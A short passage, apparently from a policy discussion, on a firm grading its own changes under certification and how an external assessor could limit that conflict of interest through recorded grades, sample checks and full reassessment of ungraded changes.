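The firm would normally grade its own changes, so it would have the same incentive as a car maker to call them harmless. An assessor could limit this by writing the grades into the certificate and checking a sample of the changes the firm only recorded. Any change that fitted no grade would get a full reassessment until the assessor decided otherwise.
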